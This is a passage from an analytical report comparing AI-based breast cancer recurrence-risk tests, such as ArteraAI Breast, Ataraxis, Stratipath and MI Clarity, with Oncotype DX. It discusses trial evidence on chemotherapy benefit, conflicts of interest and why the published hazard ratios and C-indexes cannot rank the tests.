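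The 23% is close to the benefit in the whole trial, where CAF lowered the hazard of recurrence or death by 24% and the ten-year risk by about 17% (from 52% to 43%). A group picked at random would probably have shown a similar benefit. Any evidence that the test predicts who benefits must therefore come from the Low group, for which Speers gives no figure.

The number of affected lymph nodes, which doctors can determine without the software, could also explain some of the pattern. Artera's score uses lymph node status, so women with four or more affected nodes may be more common in the non-low group, and Albain and colleagues found that those women benefited most from chemotherapy.

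The result for women with one to three nodes avoids most of this problem, but it is hard to reconcile with the original trial. Chemotherapy had almost no average effect in those women (a hazard ratio of 0.98), so if it helped the non-low half by 26%, it must have appeared to harm the Low half. If each half had the same number of recurrences and deaths, the Low group's hazard ratio would have to be about 1.3, and "minimal apparent benefit" doesn't suggest harm on that scale. The most likely explanation is that the women whose slides survived had somewhat different results from the whole trial, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

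Speers goes further in the VJOncology interview, saying that Low patients had "no benefit from chemotherapy" and are candidates for leaving it out. (The automatic transcript calls the model MammaPrint, which is another company's gene test.) This is a serious claim to make about node-positive women, because even in the Low group, 26% had a recurrence or a new breast cancer, or died, within ten years. In the whole trial, about three-quarters of such events were recurrences. If the same was true of the Low group, and chemotherapy did prevent a quarter of recurrences, then without it about five in a hundred women would have a recurrence they could have avoided.

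CAF can also cause harm. In the original trial, four of the 1,106 women treated with it died during the first year, while none of those on tamoxifen alone did. Later, 25 of 1,084 women treated with CAF developed heart failure and nine developed leukaemia or a related bone marrow disease. Among 346 women on tamoxifen alone, one developed heart failure and none developed these marrow diseases. A test that could identify women who would not benefit from chemotherapy would be very valuable, so it is worth doing a proper interaction analysis.

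*External validation of a MMAI model for prognosis and chemotherapy benefit prediction*, by Speers, Piehler and colleagues, has 14 authors, five of whom are Artera employees, according to its disclosures. The others include Kathy Albain, who led the original trial, and William Barlow, the trial's statistician, who declared no outside ties.

### What happened when a trial tested the Recurrence Score

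Oncotype DX has been through the same stages. Researchers measured the Recurrence Score in 367 stored samples from S8814 and found a pattern much like the one Speers describes. Cooper, Nalbant and colleagues (2025), in *Gene expression profiling tests to guide adjuvant chemotherapy decisions*, give the hazard ratios for chemotherapy over ten years:

| Recurrence Score | Hazard ratio with chemotherapy (95% interval) |
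|---|---|
| Below 18 | 1.02 (0.54–1.93) |
| 18 to 30 | 0.72 (0.39–1.31) |
| 31 or more | 0.59 (0.35–1.01) |

The benefit seems to grow steadily with the score, but the intervals overlap widely. After adjustment for the number of affected nodes, the interaction was significant for the first five years (p = 0.029) but not quite over ten (p = 0.053 in the review's table; its text has 0.53, apparently a misprint).

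SWOG then ran a new trial, RxPONDER, to test whether the pattern was real. It randomly assigned 5,083 women with one to three affected nodes and a Recurrence Score of 25 or lower to endocrine therapy with or without chemotherapy. *21-Gene Assay to Inform Chemotherapy Benefit in Node-Positive Breast Cancer* (Kalinsky, Barlow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the relative benefit of chemotherapy did not rise with the score, although the investigators had expected it to. Cooper and colleagues give the p-value for the interaction between score and chemotherapy as 0.35.

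Menopause mattered instead. The outcome here is the share of women alive at five years without a recurrence or a new cancer:

| | Endocrine therapy only | With chemotherapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postmenopausal | 91.9% | 91.3% | 1.02 (0.82–1.26) |
| Premenopausal | 89.0% | 93.9% | 0.60 (0.43–0.83) |

The p-value for the difference between the two groups was 0.008. Chemotherapy prevented one of these events in about five of every 100 premenopausal women and had no measurable benefit for postmenopausal women. SWOG reports that among premenopausal women, the absolute benefit was larger at higher scores, but the relative benefit was not. So within this range, the Recurrence Score behaved like a prognostic test.

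The National Cancer Institute's *Some postmenopausal women with breast cancer may forgo chemotherapy* suggests that chemotherapy may have helped the premenopausal women by bringing on menopause. The results by age fit this explanation. Premenopausal women aged 50 or over, who were already close to menopause, did not benefit, while those under 50 had a hazard ratio of 0.48, according to NEJM Journal Watch. This makes Artera's choice of 50 as the dividing line look reasonable, but it also means that the score may have little to do with why younger women benefit.

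RxPONDER enrolled nobody with a score above 25. In the S8814 samples, the benefit from chemotherapy had been clearest at scores of 31 and above, so RxPONDER didn't test the most important part of the prediction. Few doctors would have agreed to randomly assign women with such high scores to get chemotherapy or go without it.

Experts still disagree about what RxPONDER established. SWOG later wrote that the trial "eventually confirmed" the Recurrence Score's predictive value in node-positive disease, while Cooper and colleagues call the evidence for postmenopausal women equivocal. S8814 had suggested that postmenopausal women with low scores don't need chemotherapy, and RxPONDER found the same, which supports SWOG's view. But in S8814, women with one to three affected nodes had no average benefit from chemotherapy whatever their scores. RxPONDER's postmenopausal patients might therefore have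 done equally well without chemotherapy even if nobody had measured their scores.

### How much the two trials can support

On a favourable reading, Artera's evidence shows the same pattern in older women in both trials, using a locked model that was trained on neither. One trial enrolled women with clear nodes, the other enrolled women with affected nodes, and the chemotherapy differed. The pattern also makes biological sense, because most chemotherapy drugs kill dividing cells, so tumours that look fast-growing under the microscope ought to respond better.

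However, the evidence for the Recurrence Score and Artera's test comes from the same two trials, B-20 and S8814, so their results aren't independent. Both tests measure, to some extent, how aggressive a tumour is. If women with aggressive tumours did unusually well with chemotherapy in these trials by chance, both tests would look predictive. Only data from new patients could rule that out. In RxPONDER, which provided such data for the Recurrence Score, the relative benefit of chemotherapy didn't rise with the score as expected, at least up to 25.

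The evidence so far consists of only one significant interaction, found in a subgroup after the main analysis failed, and a second trial with no published interaction test. This doesn't show that the score fails to predict benefit. B-20 as a whole included many younger women, in whom chemotherapy may partly work in another way, and a real interaction is easy to miss in a trial of that size.

Treatment has changed, too. Women in both trials took tamoxifen, whereas most postmenopausal patients today take an aromatase inhibitor, and some add a CDK4/6 inhibitor. These drugs leave less risk for chemotherapy to remove. Modern chemotherapy often includes taxanes, which neither trial used. Giving tamoxifen during chemotherapy is also outdated. In S8814, ten-year disease-free survival was 60% when women finished CAF before starting tamoxifen and 53% when they took both together, a difference just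 short of significance. It is unknown whether a score that predicted the effect of CMF in 1990 also predicts the effect of today's drugs.

Whether the test can tell who benefits from chemotherapy hardly matters for a 60-year-old woman with clear nodes and a Low result, because her risk is already so low. It matters more if her result is High. In the FDA study, High patients on endocrine therapy alone had a ten-year risk of 12.4%. Chemotherapy would prevent about six metastases per hundred such women if the 52% reduction from B-20 holds, but only about three if the reduction is a quarter, and her oncologist can't yet tell her which figure is right.

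## How do other AI tests of recurrence risk perform?

Artera calls ArteraAI Breast the "first and only FDA-cleared digital pathology-based risk stratification tool for breast cancer". That still seems to be true in early December 2026, but only because the claim is limited to FDA-cleared tests that use digital pathology. At least six other AI models estimate a similar risk for similar patients, and their developers have tested several of them on more people than Artera's FDA study included.

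### The "first and only" claim

Two rival slide tests had European CE marks before the FDA cleared Artera's test. *Validation of an AI-based solution for breast cancer risk stratification* describes Stratipath Breast as the first AI image-analysis tool of its kind with a CE mark. Waiv, a Paris company formerly called Owkin Dx, announced in April 2026 that its test, RlapsRisk BC, had a CE mark.

The American half of the claim is harder to check. *Deep learning on histopathological images to predict breast cancer recurrence risk* (Shamai, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists PreciseDX, Stratipath, Ataraxis and RlapsRisk as "regulatory-approved" commercial tools but does not name the regulators. If the FDA had cleared any of them before May 2026, Artera's claim would be false. Such a clearance is unlikely, because the FDA had no category for this kind of software until it authorised ArteraAI Prostate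 in July 2025.

The FDA cleared MammaPrint in 2007 and Prosigna in 2013, so ArteraAI Breast is not the first FDA-cleared test of breast cancer recurrence risk. Those two tests measure gene expression, so they don't count as digital pathology.

They also exclude TumorSight Risk, which the FDA cleared in October 2026. This software from SimBioSys combines a breast MRI scan with pathology and clinical data. OncLive's *FDA Clears TumorSight Risk, an MRI-Derived AI Recurrence Tool* (2026) reports a validation study of 2,138 patients, in which the ten-year recurrence-free rate was 88.9% in the low-risk group and 69.6% in the high-risk group. The hazard ratio was 2.81 (2.03–3.88), or 2.18 (1.35–3.52) after adjustment for clinical factors.

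TumorSight Risk can give a result before surgery, whereas ArteraAI Breast needs the removed tumour. But many patients never have a breast MRI.

### Ataraxis Breast and Oncotype DX

Ataraxis Breast covers all the main types of invasive breast cancer. *Multi-modal AI for comprehensive breast cancer prognostication* (Witowski, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used data from 8,161 patients in seven countries, 4,659 for training and 3,502 for evaluation. A network already trained on 400 million patches of tissue from many kinds of cancer turns the slide into numbers. The developers trained one set of models on those numbers and another on eight clinical facts, including tumour stage, node status, age and receptor status.

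The final score is a simple average of an image score and a clinical score, so a doctor could in principle see how much of a patient's risk came from the slide. ArteraAI Breast gives a single score that doesn't show this.

Three of the evaluation groups consisted of HR-positive, HER2-negative patients who had also had Oncotype DX. The C-indexes were:

| Group | Patients | Ataraxis Breast | Oncotype DX |
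|---|---|---|---|
| Karmanos Cancer Institute | 168 | 0.62 (0.49–0.76) | 0.54 (0.41–0.68) |
| Basel | 269 | 0.70 (0.60–0.80) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Chicago | 421 | 0.67 (0.58–0.77) | 0.71 (0.61–0.81) |
| Combined | 858 | 0.67 (0.61–0.74) | 0.61 (0.49–0.73) |

Oncotype DX did better in the largest group, and the confidence intervals for the combined results overlap widely. Witowski and colleagues argue that the overlap doesn't prove the tests perform equally well, because the C-index is insensitive to improvements. They are right, but 67 recurrences and related events among 858 patients are too few to establish which test is better.

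The comparison was also somewhat unfair to Oncotype DX, because doctors had used its results to choose treatment and because only Ataraxis Breast took account of tumour size and node status.

The result for the image score is more persuasive because that score still predicted recurrence after adjustment for the Recurrence Score and all the clinical facts used in the test. The full Ataraxis score and the Recurrence Score were only weakly correlated (0.16, where 1 is perfect correlation), so the two tests seem to measure largely different things.

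### Genes for early recurrence, slides for late

Joseph Sparano's team built separate models from the slides, gene activity and clinical data of TAILORx patients, and then combined the models. Their work is the best evidence on what each kind of data contributes. The gene model used 99 genes, 42 of them from five commercial tests.

Gene data was the best single predictor of distant recurrence in the first five years, with a C-index of 0.757, according to The ASCO Post. The 21 genes in Oncotype DX reached 0.738 on their own, so the extra genes added little. After year five, Oncotype DX's C-index fell to 0.518, hardly better than the 0.5 of random guessing. Slides were then the best single predictor, at 0.637, and combining all three kinds of data raised the C-index only to 0.656.

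These figures come from cross-validation. The team trained each model on four-fifths of the development patients, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every patient had been in a test group. Cross-validation is a weaker check than testing on patients set aside from the start. The combined model also outperformed Oncotype DX in patients set aside that way, with a C-index for late recurrence of 0.705 against 0.527, AACR reports.

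Chemotherapy can't easily explain why Oncotype DX predicted recurrences after year five so poorly. Patients with high scores in TAILORx had chemotherapy, but chemotherapy mostly prevents early recurrences, which Oncotype DX predicted well.

A second team found the same pattern in TAILORx. Its slide model, AI-Path, had a C-index of 0.650 for late recurrence, compared with 0.568 for the Recurrence Score, according to ESMO Daily Reporter. This only partly confirms the first team's result, because the two teams together used more patients than the trial enrolled, so at least several hundred must be in both analyses.

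Slides may predict later recurrences better because they preserve the tissue around the cancer cells. SABCS's *Rapid Fire 3* describes an AI measure of that tissue, also tested in TAILORx. The measure added a little information to clinical factors and the Recurrence Score. After adjustment for both, the rate of distant recurrence was 14% higher for each standard deviation increase in the measure (hazard ratio 1.14, 1.04–1.25).

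Sparano's combined model would not replace gene testing, since it needs RNA as well as a slide.

### Stratipath Breast and the pathologist's grade

A slide model's ability to predict late recurrence may depend on what its developers trained it to recognise. Stratipath Breast analyses one slide and uses no clinical data. It was developed from DeepGrade, a network trained to distinguish grade 1 tumours from grade 3.

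In the Swedish validation study of 2,719 patients at two hospitals, high-risk patients with receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer had 2.76 times the rate of recurrence or new cancer in the other breast (1.63–4.66). The researchers adjusted for age, tumour size, nodes and receptor status, but not grade.

Pouplier and colleagues compared Stratipath's five risk groups with pathologists' ordinary grade in 2,466 postmenopausal Danish women who hadn't had chemotherapy. The C-index for distant recurrence was 0.71 with Stratipath and 0.72 with grade. Both models appear to include age, tumour size, node status and oestrogen receptor level. The software predicted no better than grade in this study, but it could still be useful if its results were more consistent than pathologists' grading.

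Johan Hartman and Mattias Rantalainen, who co-wrote the Danish study, hold leadership roles and stock in Stratipath, according to the disclosures for Hartman, Gray and colleagues, *Prognostic validation of artificial intelligence (AI)–based Stratipath breast risk stratification in TAILORx*. Their stake in the company makes the study's unfavorable result easier to believe.

Stratipath's high-risk patients had twice the rate of distant recurrence of its low-risk patients in the first five years (2.01, 1.49–2.71), and the difference was mostly limited to that period. This is the opposite of the TAILORx pattern. Grade itself loses much of its value after year five, so a network trained on grade probably would too. A network trained on recurrences over many years can learn other features.

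Artera trained its model on metastases, so the TAILORx models are probably a better guide to its performance. But in the Danish study, a slide test predicted recurrence well without improving on tumor grade, so it matters that there is no comparison with grade for ArteraAI Breast.

Before using Stratipath, each laboratory also scans 45 slides, 15 of each grade, so that the system can adjust to the laboratory's scanner. ArteraAI Breast appears to have no such step. A similar adjustment might have reduced the differences between its Philips and Leica scores.

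### Longer or stronger treatment

Most of these tests estimate risk at diagnosis. *Development and Validation of a Multimodal–Multitask Deep Learning Approach* (Mamounas, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes MI Clarity, a test for women who have finished about five years of endocrine therapy and must decide whether to continue. The test comes from Caris Life Sciences and the NSABP.

The developers used slides from 2,271 postmenopausal women in NSABP B-42, a trial that randomly assigned patients to five more years of the aromatase inhibitor letrozole or a placebo. The model combines the slide with age, node status and type of surgery. It was also trained to predict each woman's lowest bone-density reading, which improved its predictions of recurrence, possibly because bone density partly reflects exposure to oestrogen. Doctors don't need to supply a bone-density reading to use the test.

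In B-42, high-risk women had distant recurrences at 5.71 times the rate of low-risk women (3.50–9.32). In 4,300 TAILORx patients who had reached year five without a recurrence, the ratio was only 1.89 (1.41–2.53).

Part of the drop is expected when a model is tested on patients outside the trial used to develop it. The patients also differed. B-42 included women with affected nodes, and the model rated 81% of them high-risk, compared with 29% of women with clear nodes. Everyone in TAILORx had clear nodes, so node status could not help the model distinguish their risks. About 86% of the TAILORx patients also continued endocrine therapy beyond year five, which may have prevented some of the recurrences the model predicted.

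MI Clarity is an example of a prognostic test that could guide treatment without being predictive. In B-42, letrozole lowered the ten-year risk of distant recurrence by 4.1 percentage points in high-risk women and 0.5 points in low-risk women. But the hazard ratios for letrozole were nearly the same, 0.61 and 0.66 (interaction p = 0.82). Low-risk women had less to gain because only 1.9% of those on placebo had a distant recurrence.

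Mamounas and colleagues do report a significant interaction among women who had had a mastectomy, but in that subgroup letrozole appeared to raise low-risk women's risk by 2.7 points. The drug is very unlikely to cause recurrences, so chance probably explains at least part of the interaction.

*Identifying Patients With Low Relapse Rate* (2025) describes a test to help decide whether patients with high-risk disease can do without extra drugs such as CDK4/6 inhibitors. Its developers used data from 6,164 patients and combined four clinical and pathological facts with ten slide features. They then tested it on 633 high-risk patients from two other studies, CANTO and UNIRAD. After nine years, 95.4% of the patients it rated low-risk had avoided both distant recurrence and death from breast cancer, compared with 76.8% of the rest.

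The developers conclude that extra treatment may be futile for the low-risk group, but the study shows only that these patients have little risk left to reduce.

### Estimating the Recurrence Score from a slide

Shamai and colleagues instead trained their model to estimate a patient's Recurrence Score. They used slides and clinical data from 8,284 TAILORx patients, keeping 30% of them for testing. The model identified scores of 26 or above with an AUC of 0.898 in TAILORx and between 0.858 and 0.903 in six outside groups.

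These AUCs are much higher than Artera's, which are just above 0.7, but they are for predicting a laboratory result, not a recurrence. The laboratory result is easier to predict because the tumour already contains the information on the day of surgery, while recurrence also depends on treatment and chance. Even so, the model's estimates account for only about half of the variation in actual Recurrence Scores.

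The argument for copying Oncotype DX is that randomised trials have already tested it. Shamai and colleagues say that a model which predicts the score can "inherit" that evidence, whereas tests trained on outcomes need their own evidence of who benefits from chemotherapy. But the trial evidence applies only partly to such a model, because it predicts the score imperfectly. A model trained only to reproduce the Recurrence Score is also likely to share the score's weakness in predicting recurrence after year five.

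The study estimated chemotherapy's benefit indirectly. It reports a benefit among premenopausal women with high AI scores (a hazard ratio of 0.63, 0.46–0.86) and none among postmenopausal women with low ones (0.94, 0.78–1.12). TAILORx randomised only patients with Recurrence Scores of 11 to 25, so the researchers couldn't simply compare treatments within each AI group. They started from chemotherapy's effect in the randomised women and simulated adding the few patients whose AI and laboratory results clearly disagreed. The figures therefore largely reflect what TAILORx had already found about menopause.

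A model that estimates the Oncotype DX result could be most useful where patients can't get the gene test. Shamai and colleagues say that genomic testing reaches fewer than 5% of patients in low- and middle-income countries. A hospital that already orders Oncotype DX would benefit more from a test that adds new information.

### Why the published figures can't rank the tests

It is tempting to line up the hazard ratios and pick the largest:

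| Test | Source | Patients | Outcome | Comparison | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ataraxis Breast | Witowski and colleagues | All main types of breast cancer | Recurrence and related events | Each 0.2 rise in score | 3.63 |
| Estimated Recurrence Score | Shamai and colleagues | Clear nodes | Distant recurrence | AI risk groups | 2.88 |
| TumorSight Risk | OncLive | Stages I to IIIA | Any recurrence | High against low | 2.81 |
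| Stratipath Breast | *Validation of an AI-based solution for breast cancer risk stratification* | Two Swedish hospitals | Recurrence or new cancer in the other breast | High against low, adjusted | 2.76 |
| MI Clarity | Mamounas and colleagues | Clear nodes, no recurrence by year five | Late distant recurrence | High against low | 1.89 |

A hazard ratio depends heavily on which patients it compares. If the rate of recurrence doubles with each standard deviation increase in a score, the same score in the same patients has a hazard ratio of 2 per standard deviation, about 3 for the top 35% compared with everyone else, and about 7 for the top fifth compared with the bottom fifth.

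Performance also depends on the outcome measured. In Shamai's TAILORx test group, the hazard ratio was 2.88 for distant recurrence but only 1.32 (0.92–1.89) for disease-free survival, which also counts new cancers and deaths from any cause. A model that predicts whether breast cancer will spread is unlikely to predict deaths from other causes, such as heart attacks.

C-indexes avoid the problem of cut-offs, but they depend on how varied the patients are. A test can more easily rank a woman with a tiny tumour and clear nodes against one with a large tumour and three affected nodes than it can rank two women with similar cancers. Ataraxis Breast had a C-index of 0.74 in 887 mostly low-risk patients, according to a 2026 conference abstract by Biswas, Tang and colleagues. Among 365 patients with affected nodes in UNIRAD, its C-index was 0.66. This difference of 0.08 is larger than the gap between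 Ataraxis Breast and Oncotype DX in the direct comparison.

A test's C-index can differ between studies even when they use data from the same trial. Oncotype DX's C-index for late recurrence in TAILORx was 0.518 and 0.527 in the two parts of Sparano's study, and 0.568 in the AI-Path study. The teams used different sets of patients and may have defined or analysed late recurrence differently.

TAILORx has nevertheless become the usual trial for testing these models. Developers presented TAILORx results for RlapsRisk BC and Stratipath Breast at the 2026 ASCO meeting. *Trial Results* (2026), from ECOG-ACRIN, the research group that ran TAILORx, describes both tests as validated in the trial but gives no figures. At least six AI models have now been tested on TAILORx slides. Some were also trained on data from TAILORx patients, which gives them an advantage over models that were not.

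No published study appears to have run ArteraAI Breast and a rival AI test on the same patients. The comparison Artera presented at ASCO was with the Recurrence Score, and the company doesn't seem to have reported any results from TAILORx.

Comparing each AI test with Oncotype DX doesn't reliably show which AI test is better. Artera's test and Ataraxis Breast have each outperformed Oncotype DX in some patients, but Oncotype DX's own C-index ranged from 0.54 to 0.71 across the three groups in Witowski's study. An AI test can therefore look impressive simply because Oncotype DX did badly in the patients the AI test's developers chose. The planned analysis of ABCSG-8 slides with Spotlight Medical's software may be the first chance for a fair comparison.
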